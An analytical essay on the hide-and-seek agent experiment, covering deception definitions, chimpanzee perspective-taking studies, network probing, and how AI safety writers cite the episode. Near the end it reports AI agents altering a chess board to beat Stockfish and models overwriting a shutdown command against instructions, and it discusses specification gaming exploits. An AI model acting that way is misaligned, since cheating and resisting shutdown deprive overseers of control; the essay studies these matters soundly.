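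To deceive the seeker, the hider drove towards the centre, knocked over the red marker, then changed course once it was past the markers and hid on the left or the right. If we grant that the robots have beliefs and intentions, this counts as deception on every definition in the table, because the seeker's estimate was wrong and was based on evidence that the hider produced and its program selected for its effect on the seeker.

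The seeker went to the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials. A seeker that ignored the markers and chose at random would be wrong two-thirds of the time, or in about 13 of 20 trials, and would have about a 30% chance of being wrong in 15 or more. The total is therefore weak evidence that the trick worked.

The details are more convincing. The hider produced the wrong signal in seven trials, including all five failures. In two of the failures, it tried to knock over the red marker and missed. In the other three, it accidentally knocked over a marker that gave away its real position. The other two wrong signals happened to do no harm. In the remaining 13 trials, the hider left the trail it intended, and the seeker was wrong every time. A seeker choosing at random would be wrong 13 times in a row only about 0.5% of the time.

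The seeker was easy to deceive, though, because it was programmed to treat the markers as accurate and couldn't learn from earlier trials. Wagner and Arkin deliberately kept both robots from learning so that the experiment wouldn't become a contest between learning algorithms.

A related simulation varied how much information the hider had about the seeker. The hider could leave tracks, a sound or a heat signature, and the seeker could detect all, some or none of these, depending on its sensors. A hider with no information about the seeker's sensors escaped in 78% of games, and one with information about all three escaped in 95%. A seeker with no sensors was wrong about 66% of the time, as expected from chance. Adding sensors generally made the seeker easier to fool, because a false trail works only on a seeker that can detect it.

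Wagner and Arkin's conditions also help explain why OpenAI's hiders might never have needed such tricks. In the robots' game, the hider's payoff depends entirely on where the seeker looks, whereas hiders in a sealed shelter score the same wherever the seekers go. Their dependence on the seekers' choices is therefore close to zero, and the program would not classify the situation as one that warrants deception.

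### What a false signal would look like in OpenAI's arena

OpenAI's agents leave no footprints and cannot speak, so a hider could mislead a seeker only by how it moves while the seeker can see it or by where it leaves boxes and ramps.

The clearest example of deception would be a decoy shelter, where the hiders close off one corner with boxes, leave it empty and hide somewhere else. A seeker on the arena floor would see the boxes but nothing behind them, just as it would with an occupied shelter. If it then fetched a ramp and climbed over the wall, it would be acting on a false belief that the hiders had created.

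A feint would take less effort. A hider could drag a box towards one corner while a seeker was watching, then double back once out of the seeker's sight. During the preparation phase, this would work only if the immobilised seekers can see, which is unclear. Chen, Fang and colleagues report that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used feints of this kind, showing troops in one place while preparing an attack in another. Agents trained largely through self-play can therefore learn to send false signals when a game rewards doing so.

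Baker and colleagues report no decoy shelters, false trails or feints among the six strategies. Their statistics on moved and locked boxes could not have revealed a decoy shelter, because they don't show whether anyone was inside. But the researchers also watched games and described other surprising behaviour in detail, so they would probably have mentioned an empty shelter that regularly drew seekers away.

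A single empty enclosure would not be enough to show deception. The hiders might have started a shelter and abandoned it or, late in training, locked some spare boxes that happened to stand close together. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the general point with an imaginary program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs it trades and keeps quiet, which looks deceptive, but nothing in the program favours silence because of its effect on anyone. OpenAI's hiders also choose their actions partly at random, so some of their games will contain misleading accidents.

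The retraining experiment suggested earlier, in which seekers always receive the hiders' coordinates, would also help to rule out accidents. Decoys are useless against such seekers, so hiders should stop making true decoys but still leave abandoned building work behind.

Decoys were probably rare in the original game because the hiders had better uses for their time. In the earlier ramp-use example, the seekers get in after 60 steps and each hider scores −24. Suppose the hiders also build a decoy, and the seekers choose between the two shelters at random. Half the time, the seekers spend 60 steps on the decoy and another 60 on the real shelter, so each hider scores 120 − 24 = +96. This raises the average score by 60 points, to +36. But a decoy would take at least two more boxes. If the hiders put the same effort into dragging two ramps to the edge and locking them, they each score +144.

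Box surfing does not clearly make decoys more worthwhile. The hiders now have reason to lock their spare boxes anyway, so arranging some of them as a second shelter would only take some extra dragging. But a surfing seeker can look over walls as it moves, so it would lose little time finding that the decoy was empty.

Decoys would also become less deceptive as the seekers learned about them. If the hiders built one decoy in every game, seekers would learn that half of all shelters are empty. A seeker facing two shelters would then correctly give each a 50% chance of holding the hiders. It still wouldn't know which one was occupied, but it would no longer believe anything false.

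## Whether the hiders represented what the seekers could see

When a hider pushes a box into the last gap in a shelter, its network may represent that a seeker could otherwise look in, in which case the hider is taking the seeker's perspective. Or it may have learned only that hiders inside a closed ring of boxes tend to score well. They score well because the scoring rule depends on what seekers can see, but the hider's network need not represent that.

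Behaviour alone rarely decides between these explanations, because both predict the same shelter. In OpenAI's arena, a hider could build a good shelter by following a rule that doesn't mention seekers: keep closing gaps until you observe nothing beyond the boxes. This would work because lines of sight run in both directions, so a gap that exposes a hider also lets it see out. Even the moving shield, which has to follow a particular seeker, needs only the rule "keep the box between us".

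Researchers who study animals have the same problem. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* describes a "behaviour reader", an animal that has learned that others go for food when their eyes are open and their bodies face it. It would pass many tests without any idea of seeing. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) cite theorists who doubt that any experiment can distinguish behaviour reading from an understanding of seeing, since an inference about what someone sees has to start from what they do. The most useful experiments therefore use situations for which the animal is unlikely to have learned a rule.

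### Chimpanzees that hid from a human

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding*, tried this with eight chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. An experimenter sat in a transparent booth with a piece of banana on either side. The chimpanzee started in front of the booth, drinking juice from a tube, and could walk round to either side and reach in through a hole. At first the experimenter let the animals take both pieces, but then began to compete, pulling the food away when a chimpanzee approached. Most of the animals soon gave up.

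In the next three tests, one route to the food was harder for the experimenter to see than the other. The second test repeated one condition from the first.

| Test | Choice the chimpanzee faced | Average share of approaches by the hidden route | Chimpanzees that hid on their first approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food behind the experimenter's back, or in front | 81% | 6 of 8 |
| 1 | Food on the side of the experimenter's chest, or of the face | 67% | 6 of 8 |
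| 2 | Food behind the experimenter's back, or in front (repeat) | 79% | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | Opaque barrier, or transparent window | 71% | 7 of 8 |
| 3 | Opaque barriers on one side, or none | 80% | 6 of 8 |
| 3 | One solid barrier, or two half-size barriers with a gap | 77% | 7 of 8 |

Across all six conditions, the chimpanzees hid on 37 of 48 first approaches, compared with about 24 if they had chosen at random. They did not hide more often as a test went on. In three of the conditions, hiding was never rewarded because the experimenter took the food away whichever side they chose, but they kept hiding.

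The choice between an opaque barrier and a transparent window gave the least clear result, because the group's overall preference for hiding was not statistically significant. Some of the animals seem to have disliked the opaque barrier, since two of them went to the transparent side in all ten trials when the experimenter left the room. The other six did prefer to hide when the experimenter was present, but leaving out animals after seeing the results weakens the evidence.

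Some chimpanzees also took detours, moving one to three metres away from the food before coming back where the experimenter couldn't see them. They did this in about 15% of trials in the first two tests, but never when the experimenter had left. They also never did it in the third test, where the barriers already hid them as they set off. Hare and colleagues call this deception and suggest that the animals were trying to hide the fact that they were hiding. The behaviour doesn't meet most of the definitions of deception in the previous section, but that doesn't affect whether the chimpanzees understood what the experimenter could see.

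### A liking for barriers

In 2000, Hare and others let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for two pieces of food, one of them behind a barrier on the low-ranking animal's side. The low-ranking animals went for the piece that the dominant couldn't see. *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* (Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli, 2002) proposed a simpler explanation. Low-ranking chimpanzees have long experience of losing food in the open and eating undisturbed along walls, so they might like food near a barrier whether or not the barrier blocks anyone's view.

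Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli repeated the contest with their own chimpanzees. By the end of a trial, the low-ranking animals were again more likely to have the piece of food hidden from the dominant. That proves little, because once the dominant has taken the piece it can see, the hidden one is the only one left. A better measure is which piece the low-ranking animal reaches for first, before the dominant comes in, and the researchers found no reliable preference for the hidden food on that measure.

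They then turned the barrier sideways, so that it stood next to the food without hiding it. Five of the six low-ranking animals tended to reach for the food beside the sideways barrier, while only four tended to reach for food that a barrier hid. The preference for food beside the sideways barrier fell just short of statistical significance and did not recur when they repeated the test. In their last experiment, they measured how long the animals took to pick up a single piece of food, and the times fitted neither explanation. Their data are therefore stronger evidence against the original result than for a liking for barriers.

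Hare and colleagues answered the objection in two ways in their 2006 study. In the last condition of the third test, both sides had the same area of barrier, but only the solid barrier hid the chimpanzee, and the chimpanzees preferred that side. This condition also tests a rival rule, "go where you can't see the competitor's face", because the chimpanzees could block their own view of the face on either side. Afterwards, the researchers offered a choice between a larger and a smaller barrier, neither big enough to block the experimenter's view, and rewarded the chimpanzees for choosing the larger. Only three of the eight chose it in most of their ten trials. With so few animals, this control could easily have missed a mild preference for large barriers. It also couldn't detect a liking for barriers of any size, since there was one on each side.

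*Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) reports an older experiment that is harder to explain by an attraction to barriers. The food was always behind a barrier on the low-ranking animal's side, but the dominant had not always watched a human put it there. Low-ranking animals got more of the food when the dominant had not watched, or when the human had since moved the food without the dominant seeing. An attraction to barriers would not produce this difference, and Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli accept that one can argue that the result discredits their hypothesis. But the low-ranking animals did not choose consistently between two hidden pieces when the dominant had seen only one of them put in place.

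### Later experiments on what apes know about seeing

In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found the preference for hidden food again, but only in some contests. The result depended on the space in which the animals competed, possibly because it changed how intense the competition was. This may be why the two laboratories disagreed.

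*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others* (Melis, Call and Tomasello, 2006) extended the result to sound. The chimpanzees reached for food through an opaque tunnel rather than a clear one. When the human was looking away, the chimpanzees chose a silent tunnel over a noisy one. A rule about barriers can't explain the second choice, though a separate rule about noise could.

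Karg and colleagues came closer to showing whether chimpanzees understand what others see or follow rules about lines and objects. They put food in two boxes, one with an opaque lid and the other with a lid made of screen. While the lids were open, the chimpanzee could see through the screen. Once the lids were closed, both looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter opposite could still see through the screen. The chimpanzee therefore had to use its earlier experience to work out where the experimenter would see its hand. The 18 chimpanzees stole from the opaque box in about 56% of trials, significantly more than half, and did not improve with practice. They had no preference when the experimenter was absent.

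A preference of 56% is small, and only six of the 18 animals chose the opaque box more than half the time in both this condition and an easier one with a transparent lid. In a related experiment without competition, chimpanzees followed the gaze of a masked human equally often whether they had learned from their own experience that the mask was opaque or see-through. Karg and colleagues also admit that a rule could still explain the success. The chimpanzees might have imagined a line from the experimenter's eyes to the food that the screen didn't interrupt. But such a rule is so similar to an idea of seeing that the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

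Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, gave two groups of apes different experience of a barrier, then showed both groups the same behaviour by another individual. Each group anticipated that individual's next action based on its own experience of the barrier. A rule about behaviour doesn't explain the difference between the groups, since both had watched the same behaviour.

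Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, object that a sceptic can always invent another learned rule to explain another result, usually without evidence that the animals had the experience needed to learn it. The case that chimpanzees know what others see thus rests on many modest results that would otherwise take many separate rules to explain. A recent paper, *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?*, accepts this case and cites the experiment from 2000 as an indication that chimpanzees take into account what others see.

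OpenAI's hiders clearly had the experience needed to learn a rule about boxes, because they played hundreds of millions of games with the same kinds of boxes and were rewarded according to the result.

### First approaches and 25 million games

Most of the chimpanzees hid the first time they approached the food, whereas OpenAI's hiders took about 25 million games to begin building shelters. The comparison is unfair, so it doesn't show that only the chimpanzees understood seeing. Five of the chimpanzees were nine years old and two were in their mid-twenties, and they had competed for food with other chimpanzees long before the experiment. They could already walk and reach, while the hiders started with random networks and had to learn how to move, grab and lock as well as how to hide. Building a shelter also takes many more steps than walking round one side of a booth.

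The contrast shows that the chimpanzees came to the experiment with an ability that worked in a new situation, and that the hiders had no such ability at the start of training. It doesn't show what the hiders had learned by the end, because a network can come to represent an opponent's view slowly, just as an animal can learn a crude rule quickly.

A fair comparison would require observing a fully trained hider's first game in a new situation. Baker and colleagues gave their trained agents five new tests, but none included a seeker, so the results don't show whether, in an unfamiliar setting, the agents could use information about what a seeker could see.

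Psychologists say someone has level 1 perspective-taking if they can work out what another person sees, and level 2 if they can also work out how it looks to that person. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) suggest adding a level 0 for agents that behave as level 1 requires, but only after extensive training on the same task. OpenAI's hiders clearly reach level 0, but it is unknown whether they go beyond it.

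### Agents that need another's view

Labash and colleagues turned the chimpanzees' food contest into a simple computer game. A trained agent plays the low-ranking animal. It gets +1,000 for eating the food when the food is out of the dominant's view, −1,000 for eating it in the dominant's view, and −0.1 for every time step. The dominant isn't trained, and only its position and the direction it faces affect the game. There are no barriers, so the food is out of the dominant's view only when the dominant faces away from it.

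After 20 million training steps, the best agent took the food in 93% of the cases where this was safe and left it alone in 99% of the cases where it wasn't. The researchers then tried to predict whether the dominant could see the food from the activity of each layer in the agents' networks, and they could do so reliably for three of the four types of agent. The information became clearer from layer to layer, then faded slightly near the output.

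This shows that ordinary trial-and-error learning can produce a network that carries information about another agent's view. But the whole task depended on what the other agent could see, and the agent could hardly have scored well without representing that or something equivalent. OpenAI's hiders had simpler alternatives to tracking the seekers' view, such as closing every gap.

In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) chose to build perspective-taking into agents that hide objects, such as a tomato or a cup, in simulated rooms. They thought perspective-taking requires chains of if-then reasoning, and they saw little evidence that standard networks with memory could manage these. They therefore gave the hider a separate module that simulates the object in a possible hiding place and runs a simulated seeker through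 the hider's internal map of the room. The module rates a hiding place higher the more steps the simulated seeker needs to find the object.

In rooms used for training, human seekers found 77% of the objects the agent hid and 80% of those hidden by people. In unfamiliar rooms, they found 90% of the agent's objects. This hider has an identifiable part that represents the seeker's search. OpenAI's policy has no such part, so any similar representation would have to be spread through the network's ordinary layers and memory.

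### Reading visibility from a hider's network

*Visual Hide and Seek*, a Columbia University project, directly tested whether a hider's network encodes if the hider is visible to the seeker. The hider tries to avoid capture using a first-person image with a 120-degree field of view, and it has no memory. The seeker follows a fixed script. It chases the hider when the hider is in view, goes to the place where it last saw the hider after losing sight of it, and otherwise patrols the arena.

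The researchers used a method called probing. They ran the trained hider through many situations and recorded the activity in the middle of its network, a list of numbers *h*. For each situation, the game engine supplied the true answer to the question "can the seeker see the hider?" The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns *h* into a probability:

*p*(seen) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w* · *h* + *b*)</sup>).

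Fitting means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best reproduce the true answers. The hider never receives those answers as labels, and its network does not change. If the formula predicts visibility correctly for new images, the network's activity contains that information in an easily readable form. Even an untrained network passes on some information from the image, so the researchers used one as a baseline.

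They did this for seven versions of the game.

| Version of the game | Games in which the hider escaped capture | Accuracy of the probe, trained network | Accuracy of the probe, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45% | 75.2% | 64.4% |
| Faster hider | 34% | 77.9% | 60.2% |
| Faster hider, rewarded for staying out of view | 33% | 63.2% | 60.0% |
| Seeker patrols at random | 23% | 94.6% | 64.9% |
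| Hider rewarded for staying out of view | 19% | 94.9% | 66.2% |
| Seeker patrols at random, obstacles also random | 18% | 95.0% | 71.2% |
| Slower hider | 1% | 81.1% | 68.9% |

Rewarding the hider for staying out of view raised the probe's accuracy to 94.9%. But when a hider with the same reward could also move faster, accuracy was only 63.2%, barely better than the 60.0% for an untrained network. The faster hider still survived more often than the slower one, and it learned to follow the seeker from behind, where the seeker couldn't see it. An agent can therefore stay out of view without its network encoding the agent's visibility in a form that this probe can read.

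The reward for staying out of view wasn't necessary either. A seeker that patrolled at random had almost the same effect, perhaps because the hider could no longer rely on a memorised escape route. The Columbia researchers conclude that a moderate disadvantage forces a hider to learn more about its surroundings, while a strong hider can get by on quick reactions. The evidence comes from seven versions of one game, so this pattern is plausible but not established.

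The network may encode the information in a way that a weighted sum can't pick out, so a low probe score doesn't prove that the information is missing. Even when the score is high, the hider may not use the information when it chooses an action.

In this experiment, a hider with the seeker in view is often visible to the seeker too, so a probe for whether the hider is visible could score well by detecting the seeker. The researchers probed separately for whether the seeker was in the hider's view. The three versions with the highest accuracy for the hider's own visibility, around 95%, also had the highest accuracy for this, around 96%. Some of what looks like awareness of being seen may therefore be recognition of the seeker.

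The untrained networks' baselines range from 60% to 71%, which suggests that the versions were not all tested on equally difficult images. The gain over the baseline is therefore safer to compare than the raw accuracy. The gain is 29 percentage points for the hider with the visibility reward and three points for its faster counterpart.

### A test for OpenAI's hiders

OpenAI's game resembles the versions that produced the highest accuracy. Its reward depends on whether the hiders are seen, its layouts are random, and its seekers are unpredictable because they learn. A probe would therefore quite likely find that the hiders' networks encode whether a seeker can see them. But the faster hider shows that the right reward does not guarantee this encoding, and OpenAI's agents, unlike the Columbia ones, have a memory and receive coordinates instead of images.

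Baker and colleagues' object-counting test was close to such a probe. The same method would work for the seekers' view, using the saved policies that OpenAI's published code can replay. Researchers would have to probe the policy network rather than the value function, because the value function receives information about the whole arena.

Predicting whether a seeker can see the hider would be too easy a test for a probe. Because of the masking, a seeker's position appears in the hider's observations only if there is an unobstructed line between them, so a probe could get most of the answers right from the presence or absence of that position alone.

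A better test is to look in the hider's network for information about whether a seeker can see a third object, such as a ramp, when the hider can see both the seeker and the ramp. The hider's observations don't include this information, which depends on where the boxes stand and which way the seeker faces, and the hider's score doesn't directly depend on it. A network that represents the seeker's view in general should encode it, but there is little reason to expect that of a network that has learned only which arrangements earn reward.

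If the probe succeeded, the next step would be to test whether the hider uses the information the probe reads. For this test, the probe should predict whether the seeker sees the hider when the hider is facing away from the seeker. The researcher would then change the network's activity from *h* to *h* + *αw*, where *α* sets the size of the push towards "seen", without changing the observations. If a hider hidden behind a wall then moved as though a seeker could see it, that information would be affecting its behaviour. Random pushes of the same size should not have this effect.

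Even that would not rule out a very good rule about lines and boxes. To do so, a researcher could borrow the screen lid from Karg and colleagues and add boxes that are opaque from the inside but transparent from the outside. In OpenAI's main set-up, one network plays both roles, so it could first be shown these boxes only as a seeker, looking in at hiders placed behind them. The researcher would then stop all training and let the network play as a hider, with both kinds of box within reach.

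A hider that follows the rule "close every gap until nothing outside is visible" would use either kind of box. One that applies what it learned as a seeker should choose the ordinary boxes from its first game. That would be strong evidence of perspective-taking because, as with the chimpanzees, the hider would never have been rewarded for that choice. Failure would be weaker evidence against it, because the network might keep what it learns as a seeker separate from what it does as a hider.

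The one-way boxes could also be used to test the pretrained agents in AgentGarten. A hider there might well write, as a lesson for the next round, that it should block the seeker's view. But it could produce that sentence from its training text alone, even if the seeker's view doesn't affect where it puts the next panel. Its choice between two panels that look the same from the inside would be better evidence of whether it represents what the seeker can see.

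## How the episode has been cited

Later writers have variously cited the hide-and-seek experiment as evidence that competition produces complex skills, that AI agents exploit flaws in their surroundings, and that these agents acquire or protect resources. Most of these accounts describe the events correctly. Writers on AI deception seem to prefer other examples, though this one looks like an obvious choice.

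### Citations and press coverage

In June 2026, the Rankless online profile of Bowen Baker, the paper's first author, listed 20 citations for the paper and 896 for a 2019 paper he co-wrote about a robot hand. The figures come from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications.

Rankless's count of 20 citations is almost certainly too low. Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper is in the index and has itself been cited, which leaves out a lot of recent work. The underlying records also contain mistakes. Baker's profile includes an article in the *Clinical Kidney Journal*, presumably by someone else with the same name. The hide-and-seek paper also circulated as a preprint before the conference, so some of its citations may be listed under a separate record. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICLR Papers* ranks the paper 15th among those from the 2020 conference. Paper Digest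 builds this ranking automatically from citations in research papers and patents, so a paper with only 20 citations would be unlikely to rank that high.

Even an accurate citation count would not show what the paper is cited for. A paper that improves on the training method counts the same as one that mentions box surfing in a footnote. Citation indexes also have poor coverage of the policy briefs and online lists where much of the argument about what the experiment means takes place.

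The press mostly wrote about the agents' ingenuity. Quanta Magazine opened its article by suggesting that the new strategies could transfer to the real world. It quoted Danny Lange, then vice president of AI at the video game company Unity Technologies, who called tool use "incredible for AI systems" and wondered whether agents with more tools would invent a ladder. OpenAI's pictures of the agents as little jelly monsters with big heads and wide smiles probably encouraged this reading. Baker was more restrained and told Quanta that the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

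Some early summaries also oversimplified the experiment. Quanta wrote that seekers lose a point if they have found no hiders by the end of the round, which makes the game sound like a contest over whether the seekers ever find the hiders. The game actually scores every step separately, so a hider that a seeker has already found can get out of sight and start scoring again.

Vitalab's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction* (2019), a summary for researchers dated the day after OpenAI's paper, lists among its highlights that the strategies "transfer well to new problems". The paper reports slight gains on three of five tests. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that hide-and-seek training did not drastically improve performance or learning speed on these tests.

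### Competition as a source of new skills

Joel Leibo, a computational neuroscientist at the AI company DeepMind, is the most prominent outside researcher to have cited the experiment as an example of innovation through competition. He told Quanta that it was another robust example, after the Go program AlphaGo. He thinks the pattern may extend far beyond games. Billions of years ago, tiny algae-like organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which allowed larger organisms that depended on it to evolve. Leibo wonders whether the whole history of life is a kind of self-play, in which living things keep having to respond to earlier innovations.

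Earlier in 2019, Leibo and three colleagues at DeepMind had argued that innovations arise when something disturbs a stable situation and the old solutions stop working. Hide-and-seek fits this description closely. A plain shelter worked until the seekers used ramps, and locking the ramps worked until the seekers surfed. Defending the ramps would have been wasted effort against seekers that had never learned to climb, so the hiders probably would not have learned to do it without improving opponents.

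However, Leibo co-wrote the work that the term "autocurriculum" comes from, and OpenAI's announcement thanks him for his feedback on the paper. His theory predicted roughly what the experiment found, which supports the theory but also gave him a reason to welcome the result.

Wojciech Jaśkowski of Nnaisense thought it was nice to know this was possible, but didn't find it groundbreaking or surprising after Dota and StarCraft. He was questioning its novelty and usefulness, which doesn't contradict Leibo's view. If competition had already produced unexpected strategies in several games, another example slightly strengthens the general claim, though it also makes the claim a little less interesting.

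Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta that he found it hard to imagine an agent trained on Dota or Go leaving its game to solve real-world tasks, whereas hide-and-seek gave agents room to develop their own tools. This overstates what the agents did, since they moved boxes and ramps that the designers had put there. The transfer tests also count against his argument, because a hider could barely carry its skills into another task in the same simulator. He is right that moving solid objects is closer to real-world work than placing stones on a Go board, but this is a fact about the environment rather than anything the agents learned.

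In the paper itself, Baker and colleagues made a narrower claim, calling the results a proof of concept and the arena's strategy space "inherently bounded". Lange, by contrast, told Quanta that nothing in the experiment prevented tool use from getting more and more complex. The arena does limit it, because the agents run out of things to do with boxes and ramps. OpenAI took a position between the two in its announcement, suggesting that agents adapting to one another "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". That is a hope about richer environments, which hide-and-seek could encourage but not test.

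More recent technical papers tend to use the game as a test bed. The subgame curriculum of Chen, Xu and colleagues, the Madrona game engine and the pretrained agents of AgentGarten all use some version of hide-and-seek to demonstrate a new method. These researchers treat the six stages of strategy as a known result to reach with fewer resources. The original paper supports this modest use of the episode better than it supports the others.

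### Whether box surfing broke the designers' intent

Writers on AI safety more often cite the experiment for its exploits. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, keeps a public list of cases in which AI systems found a way round their assigned task. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post introducing the list, she says the category is somewhat vague but is meant for clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. DeepMind counted around 60 examples in a 2020 post, which defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally written without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a student games the specification by copying someone else's homework to get the right answers.

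A copy of the list *Specification Gaming Examples* has an entry for hide-and-seek that describes four behaviours as exploits of the physics simulator: box surfing, running away endlessly with a box, forcing ramps out of the play area, and using a ramp to launch into the air. That isn't quite right for endless running, which needed only an arena without an enforced edge.

Two other entries on the list are clear cases, in which the score went up but the designer didn't get the intended behaviour. An agent in a boat-racing game earned points by circling and hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Someone who attached a neural network to a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors, hoping it would learn not to run into things. The vacuum learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

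Box surfing doesn't fit this pattern. The designers wanted seekers to get hiders into view, and a surfing seeker has a hider in its line of sight at every step for which it gets a point. The other three exploits don't fit the pattern either. For example, a hider that runs away behind a box forever is still hidden, as the designers wanted.

The best counterargument is that the designers also had intentions for how the physics should work. OpenAI presented the work as tool use in a "high fidelity physics simulator", and part of the appeal was that the skills might carry over to real objects. Surfing, which depends on pushing a box while standing on it, will not carry over. Baker and colleagues seem to have accepted this. In the paper's discussion they list surfing among the ways that agents exploited small inaccuracies in the design of the environment, and call for research into building environments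 without such "unwanted behaviors".

The designers added a penalty to stop endless running, but they kept the movement rule that allowed surfing and reported surfing as the fifth of six stages. Surfing surprised them and went against their intentions for the physics, though not badly enough for them to remove it. It did not go against their intentions for the game. Endless running is a better example of a behaviour they didn't want, but it gets far less attention.

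Tim Rudner and Helen Toner mention surfing in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, among cases of simulated robots that exploit bugs to move in physically impossible ways. They distinguish three levels of specification: what the designer wants (the ideal specification), the objective the designer writes down (the design specification), and what the system then does (the revealed specification). Most of their examples involve a gap between the first two. For example, a social media company may want to keep users engaged without radicalising them, but train its system on engagement alone.

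In hide-and-seek, the written objective matched the game well. The mismatch was in the rules of movement, which are part of the environment. Calling it a "bug" is slightly misleading, because the simulator applied forces to the agents just as the designers had specified. A ramp that goes through a solid wall is closer to a bug in the usual sense.

Rudner and Toner add that exploits of this kind usually become obvious well before anyone deploys a system, so they matter more to engineers than to policymakers. They worry more about slow, subtle failures that don't appear in tests. Surfing did become obvious, but only about 270 million games after ramp defence. If the researchers had stopped training at ramp defence, they would have published an arena with a gap nobody knew about, and a user with more computing power might have found it later. This makes the episode more relevant to policymakers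 than the brief suggests.

Quanta describes surfing as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined, while Krakovna lists it as an exploit, and both descriptions are fair. The experiment is also cited as a case of open-ended innovation, but two of its six stages resulted from the movement rule. Surfing, the fifth stage, depended on that rule, and the sixth was a defence against surfing. An environment with more realistic movement would probably have produced only four stages.

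### Whether locking boxes is power-seeking

A third group of writers is interested in the locks. They start from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because these help with almost any goal.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites hide-and-seek as an example of rudimentary AI systems "discovering" (the quotation marks are his) that it is useful to acquire resources. The agents had no direct incentive to touch the boxes and ramps, but their strategies depended on controlling them. Carlsmith calls these objects resources because what an agent does with them can make a large difference to its reward. He argues that if money, computing power or social influence would similarly help a more sophisticated system with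 its objective, one should expect its plans to reflect that.

Carlsmith cautions that the environment is very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the agents do. He adds that nobody was trying to discourage them from seeking resources, and that the experiment seems designed to find out whether tool use would emerge. He also observes that ramps are of no obvious use to the hiders, who control them only because the seekers could use them.

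These caveats matter because Carlsmith is mainly concerned with misaligned power-seeking, which he defines as active efforts to gain and keep power in ways the designers did not intend, arising from problems with the system's objectives. Locking a box meets almost none of this definition. The designers gave the agents that action and hoped they would use it, and nothing was wrong with the objective. Carlsmith uses the episode only to illustrate an incentive, and it works for that purpose.

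*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from advanced AI, uses the episode in the same way but with fewer reservations. It describes the hiders' barriers and the seekers' ramps correctly, and notes that neither team got points for controlling objects. But it presents this behaviour as keeping an agent's options open, then moves straight on to advanced systems that might take control of resources from humans. That is an odd description of the hiders, who carry out one building plan and then sit still for the rest of the game, and whose locks mostly close off the seekers' options.

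The order in which the strategies appeared is also evidence against a general tendency to gather resources. The hiders could lock boxes after about 25 million games, but they left the ramps alone for another 85 million, until the seekers learned to climb them, and left the spare boxes loose for more than 400 million, until the seekers learned to surf. Locking a box takes a single action once an agent is beside it, so agents that generally secured whatever might be useful would have started earlier.

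The versions of the game with food, which papers citing the experiment tend not to mention, give somewhat better support for convergence. The hiders moved boxes and enclosed things with them under three different reward schemes: one based on staying out of sight, one based on both staying out of sight and food, and one based on food alone. However, the arenas contained little else that an agent could use, so the agents had few other means to converge on.

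#### The mathematical argument

Alex Turner and colleagues formalized instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In their account, an agent has power in a situation, roughly, if it could do well from there under many different rewards. They study Markov decision processes, a standard model in which a single agent makes a series of decisions and always knows the state of its environment. They prove that, under certain conditions, for most rewards the agent might have, the best policies tend to keep its options open. They also conjecture that when an agent values future rewards nearly as much as present ones, its best policy will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

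OpenAI's agents do weigh future rewards heavily. With a discount factor of 0.998, a reward at the last step of a game counts for about three-quarters as much as one at the start of the scoring phase. In other respects, they are far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Both are true of hide-and-seek, where the opponents also keep changing.

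By the informal definition, a lock gives the hiders power over the seekers, because the hiders can still release the box and use it for something else, while the seekers cannot. But when the hiders force a ramp out of the arena, neither team can use it. An agent that only wanted to keep its own options open would have no reason to do that, but an agent that gains exactly what its opponent loses would, because reducing its opponent's options is as good as adding to its own.

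Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal account of when an agent that seeks power also takes it away from others. This part of the argument matters most for humans, who would be the other agents. Hide-and-seek can't help with it because the scoring rule already puts the two teams in conflict. Apart from the penalty for leaving the play area, the seekers lose a point whenever the hiders win one. A more informative experiment would add a third party whose success doesn't lower the hiders' score, such as an agent that needs one box for its own task, and check whether the hiders leave it a box.

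Recent experiments on power-seeking look quite different. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, researchers often measure power-seeking by whether a model evades human control or beats humans by illegitimate means. In one experiment it describes, AI agents playing against the powerful chess program Stockfish occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially after being told they could not win by normal play. In another, models partway through a series of maths problems were told to shut down, and some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to.

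Those agents broke a rule or disobeyed an instruction, whereas a hider that locks a box is playing the game as intended, against another program, with no human involved. Locking the box would not count as power-seeking by the standards of this newer research.

### Surveys of AI deception

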